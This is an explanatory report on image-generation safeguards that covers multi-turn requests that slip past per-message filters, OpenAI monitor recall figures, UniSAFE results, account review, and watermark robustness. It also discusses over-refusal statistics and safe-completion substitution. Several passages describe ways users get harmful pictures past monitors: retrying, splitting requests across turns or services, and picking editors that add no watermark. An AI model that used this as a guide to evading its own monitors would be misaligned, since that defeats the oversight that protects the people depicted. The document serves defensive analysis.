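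If all three features are visible in the final picture, the output check can catch it without access to the conversation. The earlier messages matter most when one feature is invisible. For example, C might be that the person in the picture is real and never agreed to appear in it. The user may have mentioned this at the start, but the finished picture doesn't show it.

Other harm is noticeable only across conversations. A flattering picture of a neighbour is probably a gift. If the same user makes thirty, each in a separate conversation, every conversation looks just as innocent, but together they suggest an obsession.

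A little probability shows how a filter can be right about every message and still miss the whole. Suppose one in 10,000 people who upload a portrait is an impersonator, and each message in a conversation is four times as likely to come from an impersonator as from an honest user. If the messages are independent pieces of evidence, the odds that the user is an impersonator after n messages are:

odds = (1 / 9,999) × 4ⁿ

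After one message the probability is 0.04%, so a filter that allows the message is almost certainly right. After six messages it is 29%. A filter that judged the six messages separately would get 0.04% each time and allow them all.

Real messages are not independent. Someone restoring an old family portrait might ask for six similar corrections, and the sixth adds little evidence to the first. A check that counted all six as separate evidence would make many honest users look suspicious. Even if the 29% figure were accurate, blocking everyone at that level would be a mistake about seven times out of ten.

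### What two moderation services flagged

Kim, Hwang and colleagues found that chatbots often refused requests that openly stated a harmful aim, such as getting past a deepfake detector. They usually refused before producing anything. But they mostly carried out requests to make a face look more natural, although these could lead to the same result.

The researchers also ran their four types of request through two commercial moderation services. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged none of them, and the highest score was 0.0166 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same tool gave an average score about seven times as high to the openly harmful instructions that EditSafetyBench paired with safe pictures. Microsoft's Azure service gave all four types a severity of zero. At most 2% of the pictures in any set scored above zero.

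These results are partly due to neither service having a category for impersonation. Both cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and OpenAI's also covers harassment and illicit activity. A portrait of a smiling person fits none of these categories, so a score near zero is correct even if the face is forged. Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy because the score doesn't measure the relevant harm.

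But a new category for impersonation would not be enough. A request to improve the lighting in a portrait contains no evidence of impersonation, and most people who ask for this mean no harm. The evidence might be in an earlier message, such as a question about whether the face would pass as genuine, or it might depend on something the operator doesn't know, such as whether the user is the person in the portrait.

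The public moderation services are also different from the checks inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's rules forbid some deepfakes of real people, and its safety tests of Images 2.5 included fabricated or compromising pictures of real people. OpenAI grouped these with religious figures and attempts to get around the safeguards. In that combined category, the two versions of Images 2.5 showed users a forbidden picture in 1.64% and 1.53% of cases, compared with 2.08% for Images 2.0. Because the category is mixed, it is impossible to tell how well the checks handle impersonation.

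Kim, Hwang and colleagues noticed another weakness in checks that treat each attempt as new. In fewer than 5% of cases, a chatbot began to make the refined picture and then refused to deliver it. The same request sometimes succeeded later. The researchers couldn't tell whether the image model had drawn a different picture or the output check had judged it differently.

Repeated attempts reduce the protection a safety check provides. If a check blocks 90% of attempts and its decisions are independent, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of blocking all five of a user's attempts. A system could examine requests more strictly after a refusal, but this would also make things harder for honest users whose first request it had refused by mistake.

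### Four turns in UniSAFE

UniSAFE is the best available test of whether several steps make harmful pictures easier to obtain. Lee and colleagues tested seven tasks, three that produce text and four that produce pictures. The picture tasks are text-only requests, single edits, compositions that merge two uploaded pictures, and a four-turn conversation in which the first message creates a picture and the next three change it.

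To write the tests, the researchers first collected, for each of 15 subcategories of harm, 20 specific elements that would make a picture break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro then placed each element in an otherwise harmless scene and turned the scene into a request for each task, so that the separate parts seemed harmless. Human experts removed unsuitable examples. Every picture task uses the same 781 harmful scenes, so differences between tasks should come from how the request is put together rather than from its content.

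The researchers tested 15 models, ten of which could edit over four turns. The table shows how often each of the ten produced a harmful picture. A dash means the model did not support the task.

| Model | Text-only request | Single edit | Two pictures merged | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | – | 53.9% |
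| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% |
| UniLiP | 60.5% | 36.2% | – | 46.7% |
| UniPic 2.0 | 65.3% | 54.9% | – | 42.7% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 28.5% | 36.0% |
| SEED-X | 57.8% | 44.4% | – | 23.0% |
| Nexus-Gen | 42.6% | 40.2% | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |

In the two commercial systems, four-turn conversations produced harmful pictures more often than text-only requests did, by 4.9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 9.9 for Gemini. The four-turn rates were only 2.3 points above the single-edit rates in both systems, and with 781 scenes that difference could easily be chance. Most of the increase over text-only requests may therefore come from editing an existing picture rather than from spreading the request over several messages, though Lee and colleagues present it as evidence that multi-turn editing is especially risky.

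Merging two pictures was the riskiest task for GPT-5, at 34.8%, but for Gemini it was no riskier than a text-only request.

GPT-5's filters also seem to have blocked a smaller share of the merging requests than of the text-only ones. Lee and colleagues scored a refusal 0, a harmless picture 1 and a harmful picture 2 or 3, and GPT-5 averaged 0.78 on text-only requests. The 26.4% of those requests that produced harmful pictures contributed at least 0.53 (2 × 0.264) to that average, so at most 25% can have produced harmless pictures. GPT-5 must therefore have refused at least 48%.

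GPT-5 averaged 1.27 on merging requests. Harmful pictures account for at most 1.04 of that (3 × 0.348), so at least 23% of the requests must have produced harmless pictures, and at most 43% were refused. These limits are approximate because the table's percentages weight every category of harm equally.

The eight open models all did the opposite of the commercial ones, producing fewer harmful pictures over four turns than from a text-only request. OmniGen2's rate fell from 55.8% to 17.4%. Since these models generally have no filters that refuse requests, the most likely explanation is that they are worse at following a series of edits. A model that loses an early detail by the fourth turn may fail to produce the harmful combination.

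This protection is accidental, and better editing removes it. In November, OpenAI said Images 2.6 kept characters and products consistent while a user edited them. Lee and colleagues also report that models with higher scores for image generation produced more harmful pictures, with a correlation of 0.53. But they calculated the correlation from only four models, so it could easily be chance.

Splitting a harmful request between a picture and a message can also make a chatbot more likely to give a harmful written answer. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 6.2% of text-only requests and 12.7% of split requests. Gemini's rate was about 36% for both.

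UniSAFE contains only harmful scenarios, so a system that refused every edit would get a perfect score. The results therefore can't show whether a company could block more of these conversations without also blocking ordinary ones. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both helped write the tests and was one of the three judges.

### Rechecking the whole conversation

The most direct defence is to give the safety reasoning monitor all the earlier messages and pictures at every turn. The monitor could then connect the requests for A, B and C, and take into account that a user had asked whether a face looked genuine before asking to improve it.

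OpenAI has trained its chat models to do something similar. It released GPT-6 Sol to paying ChatGPT users and GPT-6 Luna to free users on 7 October 2026. The system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a separate section on multi-turn attempts to bypass the models' safety training. The journalist 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reported that both models resisted these attempts better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at every level of effort the testers allowed the attacker. The attacks adapted to the model's replies, so this is a harder test than a fixed list of messages.

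According to 鲍, OpenAI also trained the models to use the conversation's history to recognise risks that a single message doesn't reveal. A moderator of successive edits would need this ability, but the tests don't show how much it helps with pictures. A chat model that recognises the danger can decline to call the image tool, but in UniSAFE only the filters around GPT-5 and Gemini ever refused a picture. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report no multi-turn tests.

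Asking a model to review its own work would be a weaker defence. Lee and colleagues had models judge whether their own outputs were harmful, then compared their answers with the outside judges'. Many leading models agreed with the judges only about 60% of the time. GPT-5 produced the least harmful content, but its agreement was also low. A separate monitor trained for the task should do better, as long as it receives the whole conversation.

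Rereading everything gets expensive in long conversations. If each turn adds one message and one picture, a monitor that starts from the beginning each time processes this many of each over n turns:

total = n(n + 1) / 2

Over ten turns, that is 55 messages and 55 pictures instead of ten of each, and over twenty turns it is 210 of each instead of twenty. A monitor could avoid most of this work by keeping a short summary of the conversation and updating it at each turn. But the summary may leave out a detail that seemed unimportant at first, and a series of harmless-looking requests depends on such details being missed.

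Over-refusal also increases with the number of checks. If a check wrongly blocks 2% of harmless turns and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, of harmless ten-turn conversations. The true share would probably be lower, since mistakes would tend to cluster in the same few conversations. For example, if someone mentioned a violent death while preparing pictures for a funeral, the monitor might flag every later edit.

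If the monitor's result is uncertain, the chatbot could ask whether the user has permission to alter the portrait instead of blocking the request. The question would do little against a determined forger, who can lie, but it might stop someone who hadn't thought about consent, and it would take an honest user only a few seconds to answer.

### Comparing the current picture with the first

Several small edits can add up to a large one even if a filter correctly judges each of them to be small. If d measures the difference between two pictures, x₀ is the original and xₙ is the result of the nth edit, then for any ordinary measure of distance:

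d(x₀, xₙ) ≤ d(x₀, x₁) + d(x₁, x₂) + … + d(xₙ₋₁, xₙ)

If each edit is limited to a distance of 0.1, ten edits could move the picture up to 1 from the original, x₀. A filter could limit the total by comparing every new version with x₀, and it would need only two pictures at each turn, however long the conversation became.

The amount of change doesn't reliably indicate harm, though. Turning the grandmother's garden photograph into a watercolour alters almost every pixel, while replacing the name on a protester's sign alters very few. The monitor would have to identify what had changed and decide whether the edited image misrepresented a real person or event. Neither UniSAFE nor OpenAI's image system cards report a test of this defence.

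The comparison should work best when the conversation starts with a genuine photograph and turns it into evidence of something that never happened. It would do little when the user starts with a deepfake and asks the chatbot to refine it, because the first picture is already a forgery and the comparison would correctly show that the chatbot had only improved it.

The comparison also adds little if the chatbot created the first picture itself, as in UniSAFE's four-turn task. A harmless invented scene is no evidence of what the user wants, and the output check already examines the last version.

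The amount of computing looks manageable for a large company. If a filter took 0.3 seconds per comparison, about as long as SafeVision took to check one picture, 4 billion comparisons a week would require about 2,000 copies running continuously. A model that took five seconds would need about 33,000 copies, and users would notice the delay. These are upper estimates for OpenAI's current volume because many of its 4 billion weekly pictures are not edits.

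### Reviewing accounts afterwards

An operator can also look for patterns after users have received their pictures. Such a review doesn't delay anyone's edit, so it can use slower models and human reviewers, and it can connect conversations that happened weeks apart.

OpenAI describes such reviews, and the suspensions that can follow, in detail only for biological risks. According to OpenAI, the review includes the image monitor's results, so an attempt to make a dangerous diagram can count alongside written questions as part of a pattern. Both image system cards also mention broader offline monitoring, with extra evaluation for high-risk categories involving minors, but neither gives error rates or the number of suspensions.

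Later review suits biological misuse relatively well because a novice trying to make a toxin may need many answers over a long period, so a suspension could come in time to interrupt the project. A fake sexual picture of a classmate may do its damage within minutes. A suspension a week later won't remove the picture from other people's phones, but it could stop the same person from making more.

The number of users makes even rare mistakes a problem. If a review of 1.2 billion weekly users wrongly flagged one honest account in 10,000, it would flag 120,000 people a week. At ten minutes per account, clearing them would take 20,000 hours of human review a week, or the full-time work of about 500 people. Automatic suspension would be much cheaper, but some people would lose access to their work because of a pattern that a person could have explained.

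Account review is also the most intrusive of the three defences. Rechecking a conversation uses pictures the user has just supplied for it, while account review requires the company to keep information from one conversation and combine it with others. If human reviewers take part, strangers may look at family photographs, medical pictures or private messages.

The company could reduce the intrusion by keeping only the monitor's verdicts and deleting the pictures sooner. A record of three blocked sexual edits in a week would reveal much less about a user than the pictures would. But users would struggle to appeal against the verdicts, since neither they nor the reviewer could check them. The record would also miss the thirty pictures of the neighbour if the monitor had correctly passed each one. To detect patterns like that, the company would have to keep some information about who appears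 in the pictures, and a database of faces is itself a serious privacy risk. Detailed records seem easier to justify for a few severe harms, such as biological weapons and child abuse, than for every possible misuse of a portrait.

### Users who divide the work between services

None of these checks can connect messages that a user sends to different companies. In the earlier example, six messages to one service raised the probability of impersonation to 29%. If the user sent three of them to each of two services, each company would calculate a probability of only 0.6%, even with a perfect record of its own conversations.

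A forger would lose very little by dividing the work. In Kim, Hwang and colleagues' detector results, a short, general editing request did nearly all the damage without the chatbot's criticism of the face. The company that runs the editor might therefore receive only a portrait and a harmless-looking request, with no conversation to recheck. A person can also open a new account, or run an open-weight editor on a home computer, where no operator reviews anything.

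Companies could warn each other about particular pictures or accounts. They already share digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, which works because those images are illegal wherever they appear. But a portrait that one person has misused may be legitimate when someone else uses it, including the person it shows. Sharing suspicions about accounts would be even riskier, because one company's false alarm could lock an honest user out of all the other companies' services.

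## Image generators and monitors that reason

When there is no conversation to recheck, an operator must rely on the image generator and the checks around it. At OpenAI, both the generator (in thinking mode) and the safety reasoning monitor now reason before they act. In OpenAI's tests, the generator produced far fewer forbidden images when it reasoned, but the filters missed a larger share of them, so about as many reached users as when it did not reason.

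### What thinking mode does to a request

The model behind thinking mode searches the web and plans a picture's composition before drawing it, according to The Next Web. OpenAI trained it to replace forbidden pictures with acceptable ones using a method called safe completions.

Safe-completion training dates from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* introduces it with a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a holiday show or building explosives, so a model that can only comply or refuse could be wrong either way. Safe-completion training instead teaches the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. With pictures, this might mean drawing two politicians in a heated debate when the user asked for one beating up the other.

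An honest user who worded a request badly still gets a picture this way. But the user may not realise that the model changed the request, and OpenAI doesn't report how often people found the substitute useful.

Google's Nano Banana Pro also alters requests to make the pictures safer. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compared it with Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, on the T2ISafety test prompts. Nano Banana Pro's pictures were safe 52% of the time and Seedream's 40%, and both did badly on violent and disturbing content. Seedream relied on blocking requests. When a request got past its filters, Seedream tended to draw something highly toxic or disturbing, whereas Nano Banana Pro often drew a milder version.

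Planning can also add harm that the user never described. If someone asks for a news photograph of a flooded bridge in a particular town, a generator that can search the web could look up the bridge and draw the right railings and shopfronts. Those details would make the fake convincing, but a prompt filter couldn't consider them because they wouldn't be in the request. OpenAI doesn't report how often thinking mode adds harmful detail, only the net effect of the harm that reasoning removes and the harm it adds.

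### How the monitor applies written rules

An ordinary image classifier scores a picture on each category it learned from labelled examples. OpenAI's monitor reasons about written rules, so it can in principle apply an exception, such as allowing a photograph of surgery despite a ban on gore. It can also consider the words printed in a diagram, which a filter for chat messages never receives because they are part of the picture.

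Written rules are also easier to extend, at least in principle. When OpenAI decided that Images 2.0 needed stricter limits on biology, it wrote a new policy and had the existing monitor enforce it. But in tests of PolicyShiftGuard and its rivals, many filters gave nearly the same verdict whatever policy they were given, so a new rule needs its own test. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the monitor with and without reasoning, so its results show how well the monitor works but not how much the reasoning contributes.

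### Images 2.0 in the two modes

For the Images 2.0 system card, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and let the model generate them. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI counted a picture as breaking the rules if the judgments reached a consensus. OpenAI then worked out which of those pictures the prompt filter and the monitor would each have stopped.

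| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures drawn | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the monitor | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of these, caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Of these, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

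Thinking mode cut the share of rule-breaking pictures by about 70%, while the share of those pictures that both filters missed roughly tripled. The two changes almost cancel out:

share reaching users = share breaking the rules × share of those missed

For instant mode this gives 22.0% × 3.94% = 0.87%, and for thinking mode 6.68% × 12.5% = 0.84%. With only 27 missed pictures in instant mode, the true rate for that mode could be from about 0.6% to 1.3%, so this test can't establish which mode is safer for the user. But the fall in recall, from 96.1% in instant mode to 87.5% in thinking mode, is far too large to be due to chance.

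OpenAI summarises the same results as 99.1% and 99.2% safe outputs. Both figures are correct, but they include all the pictures that broke no rule even before any filtering. In instant mode, these made up 78% of the pictures.

### Whether the remaining pictures are harder to catch

Recall could have fallen without the filters getting worse. If a generator produces 100 forbidden pictures, 90 of them blatant and ten subtle, a filter that catches all the blatant ones and half the subtle ones has a recall of 95%. If the generator then stops producing 80 of the blatant pictures, the filter catches 15 of the remaining 20. Its recall drops to 75%, although it works exactly as before and still lets five forbidden pictures reach users.

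OpenAI's counts fit this explanation well. Readers can use them to calculate how many forbidden pictures would have reached users if one or both filters had been switched off.

| Filters running | Instant mode | Thinking mode | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% | 70% |
| Prompt filter only | 5.0% | 3.5% | 30% |
| Monitor only | 2.8% | 1.5% | 45% |
| Both | 0.87% | 0.84% | 4% |

Thinking mode helps less as filters are added, because the filters would have stopped most of the forbidden pictures it prevents. It reduced forbidden pictures by 81% for prompts that the prompt filter flagged, but by only 30% for prompts that the filter passed. The generator's reasoning and the prompt filter seem to catch many of the same blatant requests.

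Thinking mode may also create new hard cases. It could turn a blatant picture into a subtler one that still breaks the rules, or add forbidden detail to a vague request. If it prevented ten missed pictures but produced ten new ones, the totals would look the same. OpenAI used the same prompts in both modes, so it could settle the question by reporting whether the 58 missed pictures came from the same prompts as the earlier 27.

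Those 58 pictures may come from a small number of prompts. The first run in thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts again, which resulted in about 2.2 pictures per prompt. A single prompt that got past the filters could therefore count more than once, so the thinking-mode rate is less precise than it would be if each picture came from a different prompt.

In thinking mode, the prompt filter caught less than half of the forbidden pictures, but it would have stopped 49 of the 107 that the monitor missed. Its catch rate was almost the same on the pictures the monitor missed (46%) as on those the monitor caught (48%), so the two filters made largely unrelated mistakes. This is a good reason to keep a simple text check alongside a more capable model.

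Thinking mode adds little measurable protection for OpenAI when both filters are running. It would matter more to a company with weaker filters, or to OpenAI if someone found a reliable way past one of its own. Without filters, instant mode would have shown users a forbidden picture more than three times as often as thinking mode. Seedream's behaviour when its filters failed shows the same risk.

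OpenAI warns that the test prompts do not represent ordinary use, so these rates can't be applied to the billions of pictures its models produce each week.

### Images 2.5 by category

In September 2026, OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 again on the same prompts. The overall rate of forbidden pictures shown to users was 1.09% for Sunburst, 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0, but rates differed widely between categories. The first two columns of figures show what else happened to the prompts given to Sunburst.

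| Category | Safe picture (Sunburst) | Blocked (Sunburst) | Forbidden picture shown: Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
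| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |

Blocking provided almost all the protection against sexual pictures. Only about one prompt in ten led to a safe picture, and users would have received a forbidden one in 0.52% of cases. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced a forbidden picture, the filters stopped more than 99% of forbidden pictures.

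On the same assumption, the filters caught only 78% of the pictures of wrongdoing. Far fewer of those prompts produced forbidden pictures, but the filters were much worse at stopping the ones that were produced. EditSafetyBench found a similar contrast between sexual pictures and most other kinds. A picture that helps someone commit fraud, for example, may look like an ordinary document.

As with the overall rates, no category showed a statistically significant difference in forbidden pictures shown. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same prompts and ignores every prompt on which they had the same outcome. Suppose Images 2.0 alone showed a forbidden picture on 15 prompts and Sunburst alone on eight. If the models were equally safe, each of the 23 prompts would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be:

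p = 2 × [C(23, 0) + C(23, 1) + … + C(23, 8)] / 2²³ ≈ 0.21

Here C(23, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 23. A difference that would arise by chance 21% of the time is weak evidence of an improvement, even though Sunburst's count is nearly half the older model's.

Some categories may have been very small. The extremism percentages all fit a set of only 39 prompts. If there were 39, the 2.56% for Images 2.0 would be a single picture, and the fall to zero would be almost no evidence about the new model.

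OpenAI did find a significant change in what the models drew. The share of prompts that led to a safe picture rose from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, and the share blocked fell. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so about three should appear significant by chance. Twelve did, though many of them overlap, since a prompt that leads to a safe picture is also one that wasn't blocked. As with thinking mode, the generator clearly improved, but there is much weaker evidence that users benefited.

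### Why the cards' figures can't be compared

Images 2.0 let through 0.87% or 0.84% in April, depending on the mode, and 1.64% in September. The new model, Sunburst, did slightly better than Images 2.0 when both received the same prompts, but comparing its 1.09% with the April figures would make it seem less safe.

OpenAI may have written harder prompts for the second test, changed the grader or revised its rules. It had probably also updated some of the filters. The April results count pictures and separate the two modes, while the September results count prompts and don't mention the modes. Any of these changes could have raised the rate, and the cards don't give enough detail to tell which did.

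OpenAI has since published a card for Images 2.6, the version it released in November. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* describes the card as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. For that model too, a comparison with an older version is meaningful only if both received the same prompts under the same rules. Google's 52% on T2ISafety is even less comparable to OpenAI's figures, because the prompts, the judges and the definition of a safe picture all differed.

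### Diagrams that could help a novice make a toxin

Most forbidden images do harm because of what they depict, but a technical diagram can also do harm by teaching someone to make a dangerous substance. OpenAI (2025) listed instructional diagrams among the new risks of its GPT-4o image generator, but ran no additional tests for severe risks at the time.

OpenAI did run them for Images 2.0. It asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biological toxins or other dangerous substances, and had a bioweapons expert check the results. The expert judged a limited number of the pictures accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI then adopted the safeguards it uses for models with high capability in biology, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires extra protection against severe harm.

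These safeguards include a biological-risk policy specific to images. The monitor applies it to all of the image model's inputs and outputs, so it should also stop a user who uploads an existing diagram and asks for a clearer version.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 pictures and found recall and precision "comparable" to those of its text filters, but gave neither figure. A test of this size could have measured recall fairly well. If the monitor had caught 95% of 772 harmful pictures, the margin of error would have been about 1.5 percentage points. Precision is harder to interpret, because OpenAI describes all 772 pictures as belonging to the risk category but doesn't say how many were acceptable. Readers therefore can't tell how often the monitor blocks acceptable pictures, such as an ordinary textbook drawing of a cell.

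For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests it normally gives language models. The image model had to draw a picture containing its reasoning and its final answer to a question about biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither version reached the high-capability threshold in either field. A model can do poorly on exam questions and still draw the occasional useful diagram, so this result doesn't overturn the expert's finding about Images 2.0. OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution, which seems sensible when a single accurate picture could matter.

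### What fixed test prompts leave out

OpenAI wrote the rules, prompts and filters, and also ran the grader. If the grader and the monitor miss the same kind of forbidden picture, the test counts it as safe. In thinking mode, the grader accepted 6,480 pictures. If 1% of them broke the rules and the filters missed them too, the number of forbidden pictures reaching users would rise from 58 to about 123. OpenAI acknowledges in the Images 2.5 card that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the findings apply only to the fixed prompts and settings it tested. Having people review a random sample of the accepted pictures would show roughly how many broke the rules.

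Neither card reports over-refusal, so the filters behind OpenAI's results may also block many harmless pictures. In OpenAI's 2025 test, a small gain in safety came with a much larger rise in wrongly refused requests. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the output check had blocked a picture of a television aerobics show as sexual. The developer had chosen a looser moderation setting and said that ChatGPT always fulfilled the same request. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that results for ChatGPT may not apply to the API.

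A fixed set of prompts also becomes easier over time if engineers use its failures to improve the filters. The score can then rise without much improvement on new requests. A fresh set of prompts would reveal this, though OpenAI would have to run the older models on it too to keep the results comparable.

OpenAI tested its classifier of child sexual abuse images more extensively than its image generators. The documentation lists trials by outside partners and an online evaluation, which usually means a test on live traffic. Similar tests of the safety reasoning monitor would show how many of its blocks are correct when most requests are harmless.

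Outside testers can also change their approach after each refusal, as a determined user would. In June 2026 a British AI security company warned that people could manipulate ChatGPT into producing sexual and graphically violent pictures, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). The warning is consistent with a failure rate below 1% on OpenAI's prompts, because testers need to find only a few requests that work, which they can then repeat.

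## Marking pictures at their source

The company whose model redrew a picture knows that AI was involved and can record this with a provenance mark, either signed metadata or an invisible watermark. A website that later receives the picture can check for the mark instead of using a detector to infer AI involvement from the pixels, for example by judging whether the face looks natural.

### Signed metadata

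Metadata is information stored in a picture's file alongside the pixels. The main standard for signing it is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose steering committee includes OpenAI and Google. According to OpenAI, the metadata can include which tool created the file, when it did so, and other details of the file's history. The company adds a cryptographic signature, which lets other software check who signed the metadata and whether anyone has altered it since.

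OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, shows the result of a sample check. The metadata names OpenAI as the issuer and gives the model and the time of creation to the second. The check found no SynthID watermark, so a picture can have the metadata without the watermark.

Ordinary photographs can also carry C2PA metadata, because Google (2025) built the standard into the camera of its Pixel 10 phones. The metadata therefore doesn't prove that AI made a picture. In a demonstration that Beebom (2026) described, Gemini identified a picture as taken with a Pixel camera and then edited with generative AI. A history like this is more useful than a verdict of "real" or "fake". For the grandmother's garden photograph, it could show that a camera captured the scene and ChatGPT later changed it.

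A valid signature shows that the record has not been altered, but the record may still be incomplete. The record is also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploading, downloading or converting a file can remove or break the metadata.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's watermark. A neural network called an encoder makes slight changes to the finished picture, and another network, the decoder, looks for them later. The encoder works with pictures from any model, so other companies can use SynthID too.

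SynthID-O, the version for partners, hides 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, enough for 17 letters of plain text. The watermark can therefore identify a model or a customer but can't hold a history of edits. OpenAI uses both metadata and watermarks because metadata holds more detail but watermarks last better.

The decoder produces a score, and the checker must decide how high a score counts as a watermark. Gowal and colleagues compare it with the scores of n pictures that are known to be unmarked:

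p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high, p is 0.05%. A checker that reports a watermark only when p is 0.1% or less should wrongly flag no more than about one unmarked picture in 1,000, as long as the comparison pictures resemble the ones it receives. With only 500 comparison pictures, p could never fall below about 0.2%, so the checker would never report a watermark. A similar calculation with marked pictures lets the checker give no answer when the score is ambiguous.

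### How well watermarks survive ordinary changes

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and several rivals on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 common changes, including compression, noise, and adjustments to colour and geometry, first at random strengths and then at the strongest setting. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged, on average, 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the strongest changes. The table shows the share of watermarks still detected after the changes.

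| Watermark | All changes, random strength | All changes, strongest setting | Several changes combined, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98% |
| WAM | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 89% | 77% | 31% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 67% | 27% |
| InvisMark | 70% | 60% | 7% |

StegaStamp survived noise and compression as well as SynthID-O did, but it usually did not survive geometric changes. It also left more visible flaws than any other method. In general, a stronger watermark is easier to detect but more likely to spoil the picture.

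SynthID-O's results are excellent, but its own developers chose the changes made to the pictures and ran the test. None of their categories covers redrawing by another company's image model, which could matter more than compression if a forger uses several tools. Gowal and colleagues also say that perfect security is impossible. Someone determined enough may remove a watermark, or forge one to make a genuine photograph look artificial. To guard against forgery, a company can store a numerical fingerprint of every picture it makes and require a match as well as the watermark. The fingerprints take up storage, and chance matches become more common as the database grows.

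Flaws in the encoder are hard to correct after release because the company can't change the watermark in pictures people have already shared. It can still keep improving the decoder.

Outside tests of the companies' detection tools were less encouraging. The online publication Indicator ran 243 tests and found that seven providers seemed to have no dedicated public tool. Of the tools that were available, only one recognised every picture its own company had made. When a tool misses a picture, the watermark may have been lost, the generator may not have added one, or the tool may have misread it. A journalist who relied on the result would be misled in any of these cases.

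### Refined deepfakes that carry a mark

A refined deepfake can lose the traces a detector looks for and still carry the watermark of the model that edited it. Kim, Hwang and colleagues didn't check their refined faces for watermarks, so their experiment can't show how often this happens. But Gowal and colleagues say SynthID marks all of Google's AI-generated imagery, so the faces that Gemini refined probably had a watermark when Google returned them. If that watermark was as durable as SynthID-O, a check would have detected it in nearly all of those faces. By comparison, Hive's AI-image service, at its strict threshold, flagged only nine of the 100 faces that Gemini refined with a chatbot's criticism.

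OpenAI adopted SynthID only in May 2026, after releasing the model that refined the faces, so those faces would have had signed metadata at most. Repeating the experiment with current editors, and checking the images for marks after an ordinary upload, would show how much protection the marks add.

Suppose the website in the earlier example, which receives 100 refined fakes and 9,900 genuine portraits, checks them for SynthID. If every fake carries the watermark, no genuine portrait does, and the check performs as well as it did in Gowal and colleagues' test under the strongest changes, the website would catch practically all the fakes and wrongly flag about ten genuine portraits. That would make 91% of its flags correct, compared with 13% using Hive's strict threshold.

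If 5% of the honest customers had used ChatGPT to improve the lighting in their portraits, the website would flag about 495 of those portraits as well, and only about one flag in six would point to a fake. The check would be right that AI edited those portraits, but like an AI-image detector, it can't tell a deceptive edit from an honest one.

A forger can also choose an editor that adds no mark. If half the forgers did so, the website would miss half the fakes, however good the watermark was.

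### What a missing mark means

A missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is genuine. The picture may have lost its mark, come from a service that adds none, or been made before marking was common. When OpenAI's public checker finds no mark, it therefore reports no conclusion. It checks only for OpenAI's marks, so a picture from another company's editor can produce the same result as an unedited photograph.

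A missing mark could still be weak evidence that a portrait is genuine. If 1% of portraits are fakes and half of those carry a readable mark, an unmarked portrait has about a 0.5% chance of being fake. But the forgers with the most to gain have the most reason to avoid marks, so the remaining fakes may include the most harmful ones. A bank should therefore keep its other checks just as strict when a portrait is unmarked.

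### Who adds the marks and who reads them

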